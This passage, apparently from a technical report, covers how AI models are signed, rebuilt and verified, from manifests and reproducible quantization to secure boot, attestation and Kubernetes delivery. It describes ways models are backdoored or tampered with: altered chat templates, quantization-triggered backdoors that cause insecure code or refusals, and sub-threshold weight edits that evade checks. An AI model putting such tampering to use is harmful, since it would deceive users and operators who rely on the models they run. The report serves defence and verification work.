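| chat_template.jinja | 91d4…a8f6 | 2c6b…07e9 |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the attacker has not changed the manifest. But the template's hash no longer matches the one listed there, so verification fails. If the attacker wrote the new hash into the manifest, the company's signature would no longer be valid. The machine would also reject a manifest signed with the attacker's own key.

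If the company had signed only the weights, verification would have succeeded, and the machine would have used the altered template. Arif and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a study of fifteen deployed models. They changed system behavior without changing the weights, through configuration files and wrappers, which are the templates and scripts that prepare a model's input and process its output. Signing only the weights left these files open to tampering, while signing the whole bundle closed that gap.

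Signing the whole bundle protects only against changes made after the publisher signs. An attacker could alter the bundle, sign all of it and upload it under another name, so users still have to check that the signature is the original publisher's.

A model's publisher cannot sign files that it has never seen. The company that deploys the model usually writes its own prompts, tool descriptions and scripts, so it needs its own signed manifest for them. Anyone who converts the model has to sign the result too. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that many people run compressed copies, which the signature on the original weights does not cover.

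### Stored keys, certificates and keyless signing

The simplest way for a publisher to sign an OMS manifest is to store a signing key and give users the matching public key. Users need a trustworthy way to get that public key, because an attacker who replaced it with their own could sign altered models. A certificate can link the key to an authority that users already trust. Publishers can also use self-signed certificates, although Red Hat warns that many organizations' security policies discourage them.

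By default, the program uses keyless signing, in which the publisher does not store a signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model. A developer logs in with an existing account, or an automated training job proves its identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. It also records the signature in its transparency log. The bundle includes proof of that record, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

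To check a keyless signature, a user specifies both the expected identity and the service that confirmed it, such as an email address and Google's login service. Google recommends keyless signing because most developers would rather not manage keys and replace stolen ones. But anyone who takes over a developer's account may be able to sign models in the developer's name.

The December 2026 warnings about P-256 complicate the use of stored keys. Sigstore's instructions for version 1.1.1 of the program, released in October 2025, use a P-256 key as the example. Publishers who keep their keys in secure hardware must use one of three elliptic curves (P-256 or the larger P-384 and P-521), none of which is quantum-resistant.

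### Who signs models

Among the large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalog has adopted signing most fully. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalog marks signed models with a badge, and users can download the signature and check it with the model-signing program.

NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the NGC service as well. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, just as an attacker can replace a checksum stored beside a file. Users can reduce this risk by downloading the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping their own copy.

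Hugging Face had not made model signing a standard feature by July 2026. Its documentation listed access tokens, access controls, malware scanning and signed commits as security features. A commit is a recorded change to a repository, and signing it shows who made the change. But ordinary model downloads do not check that signature, so a signed commit does not replace a manifest that users verify on their own machines.

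Some companies sign the models they host on Hugging Face. Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had signed all its Command models there. IBM signs Granite models under a named IBM identity but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has tried signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that OMS is integrated into Kaggle, but the details describe a prototype and an experiment, which is weaker evidence than NVIDIA's statement that it signs every model. In the prototype, Kaggle signed each model during upload using the uploader's identity on the site, so authors had no extra steps. Automatic signing could greatly increase the number of signed models. But a signature made at upload shows only which account supplied the files, not whether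 they match what the developer trained. Someone using a stolen account would also get a valid signature.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so verifying its signature would not detect a change made between training and signing. CoSAI suggests adding a second signature at publication.

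CoSAI also proposes three levels of maturity for model signing:

- **Basic artifact integrity.** The producer signs the finished model, so users can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.
- **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signatures also link a model to the models and other components it came from. A user of a customized model could trace it back to the original.
- **Structured attestations and policy.** The producer signs detailed records of how it developed and tested the model. An organization's software can then apply rules automatically, for example by rejecting models trained on data that the organization does not trust.

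The signatures from NVIDIA, Cohere and IBM provide the basic level. The higher levels are mostly still plans. In September 2025, CoSAI said that support for signed records of a model's origin was a goal for future releases of the model-signing program. CoSAI recommends OMS over several older formats, but some of its editors and contributors helped develop OMS, so the recommendation is not independent.

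### Who checks the signatures

Model signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model, as CoSAI says, but only for users who check the signatures. Checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that producers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that enforcing the check when a server downloads one is still a manual task. Sigstore has released an add-on that automates the check for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The announcement, *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, acknowledges that Sigstore's signing tools leave enforcement to the user.

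Nguyen and colleagues looked for checks in developers' own code. They began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them mentioned in 5,040 GitHub repositories. They then analyzed 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in how developers used these models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Some developers passed a flagged model straight to a loading function with trust_remote_code switched on.

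The sample probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Flagged models are less likely than NVIDIA's or IBM's to have signatures that anyone could check, and the flagged model mentioned most often was a Hugging Face test file. The method also finds common patterns, so it could miss a few careful developers and any checks a company runs elsewhere before deployment. Still, these developers were loading models that a public database had already flagged, and checking a signature takes more effort than looking up a warning.

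## Converted models that the original signature does not cover

Many people run copies of models compressed by quantization, which rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits. This produces a new file with a new hash, so the developer's signature cannot match it, even if the person who made the copy was honest.

### How quantization produces a new file

Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers. Storing each weight in about 5 bits instead shrinks a 16-gigabyte model to about 5 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops.

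The free program llama.cpp, which makes and runs models in the GGUF format, divides the weights into small blocks. In the simplest case, it stores one number, the scale, for each block and a small whole number, the code, for each weight. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 gets the code 7, which is later converted back to 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. For many formats, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error across the block.

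The contents of the new file depend on:

- the full-precision weights;
- the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets;
- calibration data, which are statistics gathered by running the model on sample text, so that the program can round the most important weights more carefully;
- other files packed into the copy, such as the chat template;
- the build environment, including the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it and the type of processor.

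Some developers convert their own models. IBM, for example, converts and tests its Granite models with an automated pipeline called *gguf*. But Liu and Tsai note that whoever converts a model is usually not the developer who signed the original.

### Why the converter's signature is not enough

If the converter signs the compressed copy, the signature shows who made it but not whether they planted a backdoor during quantization. Neither this signature nor the developer's signature on the original file shows that the copy came from the original.

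When a developer such as IBM converts its own model, users have one fewer party to trust. They still can't tell from a signature on the output whether an attacker tampered with the conversion pipeline. To check, someone else has to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and compare the hashes.

### Independent rebuilding in Debian

Ordinary software has a similar problem, because most people install ready-made programs instead of compiling the published source code. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical file.

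Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, shows that independent rebuilding can work at scale. When its servers build a package, they save a description of the build environment. Other machines use that description to recreate the environment, rebuild the package and compare the result with the one Debian distributes. Levsen (2026) reported in *Reproducing Debian in the real world* that the success rates for Debian's next release were 97.2% on standard PC processors and 97.7% on 64-bit Arm processors. Differences most often came from timestamps and build folder names, which developers can usually standardize.

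The Reproducible Builds project also runs a harder test that varies the build environment. For the same release on PC processors, 95.4% of packages passed. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team considers the easier test more relevant to users because it checks the files they install.

In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now blocks a package from entering the next release if it is new and others cannot reproduce it, or if it was reproducible and no longer is. In a follow-up message, Gevers said the team would allow exceptions.

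Users can also require a rebuild before installation. Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration in which a Debian machine requires signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before it installs a package.

Rebuilding gets harder as software ages. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarized a study of 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalog of open-source Android apps, had previously reproduced exactly. The researchers could still rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those rebuilds were identical to the originals. Most failures happened because software that the build needed was no longer available.

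### An attempt to rebuild popular models

Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders could rebuild quantized models in the same way. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. For the remaining 198, they checked whether outsiders could obtain the full-precision weights and any calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantizer's version and the build environment. No repository met all these conditions.

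This result is partly due to the GGUF file format, which has no standard field for the build environment. The researchers therefore searched the model cards too, the pages where publishers describe their models. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, target processor or floating-point setting used to build it. The weights and calibration data were easier to find, and both appeared to be available for as many as 148 of the repositories.

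To see whether the missing information mattered, the researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, all published by bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. From each repository they chose one file in the popular Q4_K_M format, which stores most weights in about 4 bits, and one in Q8_0, which uses about 8. The table shows how many of each file's tensors (the grids of numbers that make up a model) matched exactly on x86, the standard PC processor type.

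| Model and format | Using only the published information | After adding the missing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | No full match |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
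| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 of 339 | 339 of 339 |

The published information was not enough to rebuild any of the Q4_K_M files. One missing setting was the exact quantization recipe. The publisher did not state on the model card that some tensors in the Qwen3.5 models had more bits than in the standard preset. The researchers recovered the recipe from the published file.

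The other missing setting controls how the compiler handles floating-point arithmetic. The standard x86 build of the newer llama.cpp release already used the right setting, but the researchers had to change it on Arm. With both settings in place, they rebuilt seven of the eight files on x86 and five on Arm. Two of the three failures on Arm were harmless because the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros.

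The Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M file failed on both types of processor. The publisher had made it with an older release of llama.cpp, which tailors its code to the machine that compiles it. The researchers tried six configurations without finding a match.

They also rebuilt a Granite model exactly on x86 once they had its recipe, so the method is not limited to Qwen. But that copy also came from bartowski, so the trial shows that exact rebuilding is possible, but not how often it would work with other publishers' files.

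Rebuilders also need the publisher's original calibration file, because the sample text alone is not enough. For one model, the researchers tried to recompute the calibration statistics from the same sample text the publisher used. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly, although they typically differed by only about 0.005%. Quantizing with the recomputed values changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

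All of these comparisons covered only the weights, so a rebuilder would have to compare the chat template separately with the developer's original.

### Why honest copies differ

Computers round the results of floating-point calculations, and when they round can affect the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, it gets 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088.

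Real programs keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller. But when llama.cpp searches for the best scale for a block, two candidates can be almost tied, and a tiny difference can make it store a different scale and often different codes. The compiler determines whether the two operations are combined, so two honest people can follow the same steps and get different files.

Liu and Tsai quantized one model in four formats on an Arm Mac and an x86 Linux machine. With default settings, the two machines produced different files for three of the four formats. Telling the compiler not to combine operations made the files identical in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality in the one format they checked. Developers had already proposed making this the default in llama.cpp, but the project had not adopted the change by September 2026.

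Debian's rebuilders can often remove differences between builds by standardizing a timestamp or folder name. This does not work for converted models because the differences are in the weights themselves. A hash comparison can show that two files differ, but not whether rounding or an attacker caused the difference.

### Why approximate checks miss some tampering

A verifier can instead accept small differences and look for suspicious ones. In tests on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using a different floating-point setting changed 0.22% of the weights in a Q4_K_M file, mostly by tiny amounts. Changing a weight's code by one step typically moved the weight about 20 times as far. Counting the weights that had moved more than a set distance could therefore detect random tampering.

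The method is less sensitive if the verifier doesn't know how the converter built the file, because the verifier must then allow for every difference that a legitimate build might produce. Under the researchers' broadest rule, an attacker could make about 2 million random one-step changes without detection.

A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and this model uses a row of numbers for each token to calculate how likely that token is to come next. The researchers changed the numbers in a single row by amounts below the detection limit. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and none of their statistical checks detected it.

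Checking that a random sample of the file's blocks match exactly is also a poor substitute for rebuilding the whole file. If an attacker has altered m of the file's N blocks and a verifier checks k, the chance of missing every altered block is about (1 − m/N)^k. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, the verifier must check about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The verifier would normally still have to download all the original weights to check them against the signed hash.

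### Attacks that exact rebuilding cannot catch

An exact match shows that the converter followed the stated process, but the inputs may still be malicious. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a model seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantized to GGUF. Quantization discards small differences between weights, so an attacker can adjust the full-precision model to hide the bad behavior without removing it from the quantized version.

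Egashira and colleagues tested the attack on three models and nine GGUF formats. They measured effects of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for insertion of chosen content and 30.1 for refusal of harmless requests. In a preliminary attempt, Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a smaller model and did not get a working backdoor. If the attack does work, everyone who honestly repeats the conversion will produce an identical harmful file, so the hashes will match.

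Malicious calibration data can cause the same problem. A signed record can show which calibration file the converter used, but not whether that file is safe.

The quantizing program could also contain a backdoor, which would affect everyone who rebuilt the model with the same version. Reproducible Builds describes a proposal by Muto and Suzaki to record which files a build reads, so that others can check whether it used the intended tools and inputs. Someone would still have to establish that those tools were safe.

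### What a signed conversion record needs

Liu and Tsai recommend that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, proposes a similar record. Its March version includes only some of the information needed to rebuild the converted model.

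| Information | Included in the March 2026 draft? |
|---|---|
| Hash of the full-precision weights | Yes |
| Hash of the converted file | Yes |
| Exact recipe for each tensor | No, only the name of the overall format |
| Hash of the calibration file | No |
| Hashes of the original chat template and other non-weight files | No |
| Name, version and hash of the quantizing program | Yes |
| Compiler, processor type and floating-point setting | No |

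The hash of the quantizing program identifies the exact program the converter used, but someone with a different type of processor cannot use the hash to build an equivalent program. Liu and Tsai found that an August revision of the draft still did not require the calibration file or a usable description of the build environment. They found the same gaps in CycloneDX, a format for listing the parts of an AI system. SLSA, a general framework for build provenance, has fields that could hold this information but does not require it.

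Sharif's draft also recommends rejecting a converted model if the rounding error in any layer is too large. Small targeted edits could pass this check. The attack by Egashira and colleagues could also pass, because it doesn't tamper with the conversion and so should produce ordinary rounding errors. The draft also relies on P-256 signatures, which publishers now have reason to avoid.

With a complete record, independent rebuilders could repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. Users could then check those results without rebuilding the model themselves.

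Without waiting for such a system, a company that deploys models can verify the developer's signature on the full-precision weights, quantize them on a machine it controls, and sign the result with its own key. Llama.cpp can quantize the weights on a CPU, without a GPU.

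## Where the check is made, from firmware to model loading

A valid signature is useful only if the machine runs the same bytes it checked. Suppose a deployment script verifies a model folder at noon and the inference server opens the folder five minutes later. If an attacker replaces a file in between, the server loads the replacement, even though the signature was genuine and the script worked correctly. Whether this can happen depends on which program checks the signature, how long before loading it does so, and who can write to the files in the meantime.

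### From power-on to the GPU driver

When a GPU server powers on, it has no trusted software running yet, so its first check must rely on something that software cannot change. Manufacturers usually put a public key, or the hash of one, in the processor or in a separate security chip. Google designed its own chip, Titan, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe as the hardware root of trust for Google's infrastructure. From there, each layer checks the next:

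1. Fixed code in the processor or security chip uses the root key to check the motherboard's firmware.
2. The firmware checks the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system, against a list of accepted keys. Most servers use a standard called UEFI Secure Boot for this step.
3. The bootloader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel checks each driver before loading it, including the GPU's. The GPU separately checks the firmware that it runs on its own processors.
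5. The kernel checks ordinary programs, if an administrator has set it up to do so.

In the early steps, each layer copies the next one into memory, checks that copy and then starts it. If an attacker changes the file on disk after the copy is made, the change has no effect until the next restart, when the machine checks the file again.

Many Linux servers have a break in this chain. The kernel uses an initial RAM disk, a small bundle of programs, to find and open the main disk. The server usually builds this bundle itself during an update, so no publisher has signed it, and an attacker with administrator rights can add code to it. Administrators can prevent this by combining the kernel and the bundle into one signed file.

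Most Linux servers also stop after step 4. Secure Boot then keeps out an unsigned driver, but an altered inference server starts normally.

### How operating systems check programs and files

One of several ways to continue the chain on Linux is the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel. In its appraisal mode, IMA checks for a signature stored with each file and blocks access if the signature is missing or doesn't match. The administrator's policy determines which files IMA checks, according to a copy of the kernel documentation published by AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution.

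That choice matters for AI systems because a program reads model weights but never executes them. The kernel can require a check on everything that executes, but not on everything that programs read, because logs, user uploads and temporary files have no signatures. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* points out that something must therefore select which reads to check. A policy written only for programs would allow an altered weights file to be loaded.

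Another mechanism, dm-verity, avoids the selection problem by covering a whole disk volume with a hash tree. Whoever prepares the volume divides it into blocks, usually 4,096 bytes each, and hashes every block. They then group the hashes into blocks, hash those, and repeat until a single root hash remains, which they can sign. When the kernel reads a block, it hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the read fails.

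A hash tree makes it practical to check a large model piece by piece. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so one 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes. A 140-gigabyte weights file has about 34 million blocks, and four levels of hashes, which add about 1.1 gigabytes, are enough to connect them all to the root. To check one block, the kernel reads at most four blocks of hashes, and the upper ones are usually already in memory.

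A volume under dm-verity must be read-only, which is inconvenient on a server that downloads new models. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes a similar mechanism for single files. When a program enables fs-verity on a file, the file system builds a hash tree and makes the file read-only. The kernel then checks later reads against the tree. fs-verity works on the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems.

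With fs-verity alone, the kernel can check only that a file still matches its own tree. An attacker with administrator rights could replace the file with another that has its own valid tree, so the server also needs a rule about which root hashes or signatures to accept. IMA and Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a newer part of the kernel, can both enforce such a rule.

With the Windows feature App Control for Business, an administrator writes a policy that lists acceptable publishers or file hashes, and Windows checks drivers, programs and code libraries against it before loading them. Windows can also restrict scripts written for PowerShell, its command language.

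Apple signs the root hash of a hash tree that covers the Mac's system volume, much as with dm-verity. For other programs, macOS checks the code against signed hashes as it loads into memory. Macs with Apple chips will not run native programs that have no signature, but they accept an "ad hoc" signature. This kind of signature names no publisher, so it protects a program no better than a checksum stored beside it.

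| Mechanism | What it covers | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|
| IMA appraisal | Files selected by a policy | When a program opens or runs the file |
| dm-verity | A whole read-only volume | When the kernel reads a block from disk |
| fs-verity | A single read-only file | When the kernel reads a block from disk |
| Windows App Control | Drivers, programs, libraries and some scripts | When Windows loads them |
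| macOS | The system volume and signed programs | As the Mac reads the files or loads the code |

### Python scripts and changes in memory

Most AI software is written in Python, and these controls often miss Python code. To run a Python script, a computer executes the Python interpreter, which opens the script and follows its instructions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel treats a script opened this way as an ordinary text file. A server that permits only signed programs will therefore start a signed copy of Python, which can then run an altered server.py. Windows App Control has the same gap once an administrator allows Python.

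Linux developers have begun to address this by adding a way for an interpreter to check with the kernel whether it may run a particular script, as described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024). Huang (2025), in *ipe*, proposed connecting this check to IPE, which until then had "no visibility into the scripts" that an interpreter executes. The kernel's documentation now includes this option. But the policy still doesn't cover scripts run by a version of Python that never makes the check.

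The pickle files described earlier are even harder to control. Even if an interpreter checked every script it opened, it could still run code from a pickle file, because it reads that file as data.

Storing Python, its packages and the company's scripts on a dm-verity volume protects those copies from changes, but it does not stop Python from running a script that an attacker has put elsewhere. The server also needs restrictions on where Python may load code from, or on who can start it.

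Some code does not exist until the program runs, so no publisher can sign it in advance. PyTorch's compiler, for example, can generate GPU programs while a model is in use. According to the kernel documentation, IPE cannot check such code.

An attacker can also change a component after it has loaded. A malicious request may be able to exploit a memory bug in the inference server and alter the running program, while the signed file on disk stays the same. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists similar threats to weights in GPU memory, including malicious devices that access the memory directly. Operating systems usually prevent programs from overwriting their own code, but they treat weights as ordinary data.

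### Recording what a machine has loaded

A machine can also record what it loads without blocking anything. Engineers call this measurement. It usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip whose registers software cannot set freely. Before a component runs, the layer below it hashes the component and sends the hash to the TPM, which updates a register:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the component's hash)

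The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. Suppose an attacker's driver loads third. Its hash enters the register before the driver starts, and the driver cannot remove it because only a restart clears the register. The attacker would need to find an input that returns the register to the value for a clean startup, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

IMA extends this record to the operating system. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, IMA logs file hashes and adds them to one of the TPM's registers, usually number 10. The log's first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which hold the startup measurements, so the log connects the files to the firmware and kernel beneath them.

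Remote attestation lets another computer check this record:

1. The other computer, called the verifier, sends the server a random number.
2. The TPM signs the number together with its register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the server from sending an old report.
3. The server sends the signed report and its log.
4. The verifier checks the signature, then repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. A missing or altered entry would give a different value.
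5. The verifier compares each hash in the log with a list of approved components.

The last step takes the most work to maintain. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* notes that files that change often have no approved hashes, so the verifier cannot check them. An AI company that updates its Python scripts several times a day would have to update its list of approved hashes just as often.

A machine that only measures its software will still run a malicious program, so the protection comes from what the verifier withholds. For instance, a company could encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to servers with an acceptable report. An attacker who altered a server's software would then control the server but not get the model. But the report covers only what the server loaded, so it would not show a break-in that happened after the server received the key.

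### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that need a larger model than a phone or laptop can run. It combines enforcement on the server with attestation to the user's own device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which the company published when it introduced the service in 2024, describes how this works:

1. Apple puts the measurements of each software release in a public transparency log.
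2. Each server, which Apple calls a node, starts through secure boot. Its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads a signed list of all the code that may run on that node. Nobody can add to the list while the node is running.
3. The node sends an attestation of its software, along with a certificate that Apple issued for the node's hardware key.
4. The user's device checks the certificate and looks for the attested measurements in the log.
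5. If it finds them, the device encrypts the request so that only nodes it has checked can read it. Otherwise it does not send the request.

Unlike IPE, the signed list also stops programs from generating new code while they run. Apple protects the model files the same way it protects the system volume on a Mac. It also left out remote login and debugging tools, so its own staff cannot use them to get around the checks.

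In an ordinary cloud service, the company that runs the servers also decides whether they have passed their checks. With PCC, Apple could not secretly install a modified release on a few nodes, because users' devices would not send data to those nodes unless the release was listed in the log, where outsiders could see it.

Apple promises to publish the software for each release within 90 days of adding the release to the log, or sooner if a newer version is available. A release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outside researchers can inspect it. Users also depend on Apple for the on-device software that makes the comparison.

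Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware key behind it, so Apple takes high-resolution images of each node's components during manufacturing, seals the node with a tamper switch, and checks it again in the data center while an outside observer watches. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of the system that prepares nodes for service.

The software on the list can still have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from a security company, reports a $150,000 award for discovering a vulnerability in the program that sets up PCC nodes as they start. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists all releases before 5E290.3 as affected. The vulnerable program was part of Apple's signed software, so a device checking the measurements would not have rejected it. Apple's openness helped, since the researcher found the flaw using a test version of PCC that Apple provides for this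 purpose.

### Attestation for GPUs

Apple first built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) entirely on its own chips, so all of the attestation came from one company's hardware. Most AI services run on a processor from one company and GPUs from another, and an attestation report from the processor does not show whether someone has tampered with the GPUs.

Recent NVIDIA data center GPUs can produce their own reports. Each GPU has a private key that NVIDIA certifies during manufacturing. When software on the server sends a random number, the GPU returns signed measurements of its firmware and security settings. The software checks that the certificate leads back to NVIDIA and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for genuine firmware. It can refuse to send the GPU any data until both checks succeed.

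The GPU's report does not identify the model, and a GPU with genuine firmware can still run altered weights. For attestation to cover the weights, software on the main processor has to verify them, and the processor's own report has to include that software.

Apple announced on June 8, 2026, that it was extending PCC to Google's data centers, where several companies' attestations must work together. The servers use the Titan chip and Intel processors with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server. According to NVIDIA, they also use its Blackwell GPUs with a similar form of isolation.

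Anyone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat these protections. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device to a server's memory and extracted keys used to sign attestation reports, including on Intel machines with TDX. An attacker with such a key can make a false report that looks genuine.

Apple's design tries to limit the damage from an attack like this. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, software attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised depends on at least two roots of trust from different vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor's hardware would not be enough to forge the attestation. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the service, and its transparency promises cover the software beneath the isolated virtual machine. Apple and Google developed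 an open-source version of that software so that outsiders can inspect it.

Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections for the service on Google's hardware during a summer preview.

### Models that arrive after the cluster's check

Companies that run many servers often manage them with Kubernetes, which can check software before it reaches any machine. To start a service, a user submits a description that names the container image to run. Kubernetes can pass this description to an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects it. One such program, Kyverno, can check that an approved publisher signed the image.

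If the description identifies the image by its hash, the controller can check the signature over that hash without downloading the whole image. The machine that later downloads the image compares the contents with the same hash, so it would detect a substituted image even if the download happens hours after the check. A name such as "latest" does not give this protection because someone can point it at a different image after the check.

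Model weights often bypass this arrangement. In KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, a helper program called the storage initializer usually downloads the model after Kubernetes has accepted the service, so the admission controller can check the model's address but not its files.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 study by the KServe contributor Georgii Kliukovkin, compares four ways of delivering a model. Two of them let an admission controller tie its decision to the bytes that arrive.

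| How the model arrives | What downloads it | Can an admission check cover the contents? | Does the machine keep a copy for other services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an image in a companion container | Container software | Yes | Yes |
| As an image attached like a disk | Kubernetes | Yes | Yes |
| As an image that KServe unpacks | Storage initializer | No | No |
| As files from cloud storage or a model hub | Storage initializer | No | No |

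The third row shows that putting a model in a container image is not enough to get it checked at admission. The image's address appears in Kubernetes only as a setting for the storage initializer, so an admission controller does not treat it as an image to check. Even when the image is mounted as a volume, current admission controllers need extra configuration to find its address.

The fourth method is the usual one in KServe. Switching to an image attached like a disk can slow the first start but speed up later ones on machines that already have the image. With a 140-gigabyte model, the first start took about 76 minutes using the image and 39 minutes using cloud storage. The image took longer because the container software writes it to disk and then unpacks it, repeating most of the work. When the machine already had a copy of the image, the next start took 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7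 minutes using cloud storage, because KServe downloaded everything again. A company that often adds copies of the same model therefore has a good reason besides security to use images.

### The cost of hashing 140 gigabytes

For models that arrive by the other two methods, the check has to happen during or after the download. Kliukovkin has proposed that the storage initializer check the files before the inference server starts. An operator could specify the hash of an approved version or require an OpenSSF signature from a particular signer. The KServe project was still reviewing the proposal in July.

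One objection to such a check is that hashing a very large model delays startup. The study measured the delay with SHA-256:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing the larger model during the download changed the time by less than 0.1%, and the small difference in the table is normal variation between runs. SHA-256 works through a file in order, so the program can hash each piece as it arrives. It must still wait to load the model until it has received the last byte and compared the hash.

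Hashing afterward added 53.4%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read all 140 gigabytes from disk again. It added only 7.0% for the 14-gigabyte model, which fit in the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory.

These figures cover hashing but not the signature check, which takes the same time for a model of any size, though checking a keyless signature may require contacting an outside service. Kliukovkin also wrote the code for two of the four delivery methods, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he has published the test software and data.

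The test machine was slow by the standards of AI data centers. The download ran at about 63 megabytes a second, much slower than a processor core can hash. Suppose a server reads weights from fast local disks at 10 gigabytes a second and one core hashes 2 gigabytes a second. Loading 140 gigabytes would take 14 seconds, and hashing it on one core would take 70. To keep up, the server would have to divide the hashing among several cores, which is possible if the signer hashed the model in pieces.

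### Between the check and the use

Checking during the download leaves a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which an attacker could change the files before the inference server reads them. In KServe, the storage initializer puts the model in a folder that several containers may share. Kliukovkin's design gives the inference server read-only access, but the folder may still be writable by another container in the same group or by an administrator who can run commands inside one of the containers.

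Restarts can make the gap between verification and loading much longer. If the inference server crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts only that container and does not run the storage initializer again. The server then loads the files already in the folder without downloading or checking them again. An attacker could alter a file days after verification and then wait for a crash or cause one.

Model images have a similar weakness, because container software normally checks an image against its hash during the download, not every time a container starts. The 11.7-second start was fast partly because the machine reused files it had already unpacked. Someone with administrator rights on the machine could have changed those files.

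Saving the result of a check can create another gap. If a system records that the model at a certain address passed, it may still rely on that result after someone replaces the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* therefore recommends linking each saved result to the hash of the model's contents.

Several methods can narrow these gaps:

- The inference server can read a file into memory, hash that copy and load the model from the same copy. It never returns to the disk, so changing the file has no effect. This needs enough memory to hold the file, or a loader that can hash and load one piece at a time.
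- The operator can store the model under fs-verity or dm-verity, so that the kernel checks each block as it comes off the disk. This also covers restarts.
- The container can repeat the whole check whenever the inference server starts. An attacker then has only the time between that check and loading, but every restart takes longer.
- A separate program can recheck the files at intervals. Sigstore's add-on for Kubernetes has a mode for this. It may find a change only after the server has loaded it.

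The second method is the most complete for files on disk, but an attacker who controls the kernel can turn it off. Kliukovkin assumes that the machine and its administrators are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a check that runs on that machine. If the assumption is wrong, only a verifier on another machine, as in remote attestation, can help.

### Hashing on the GPU

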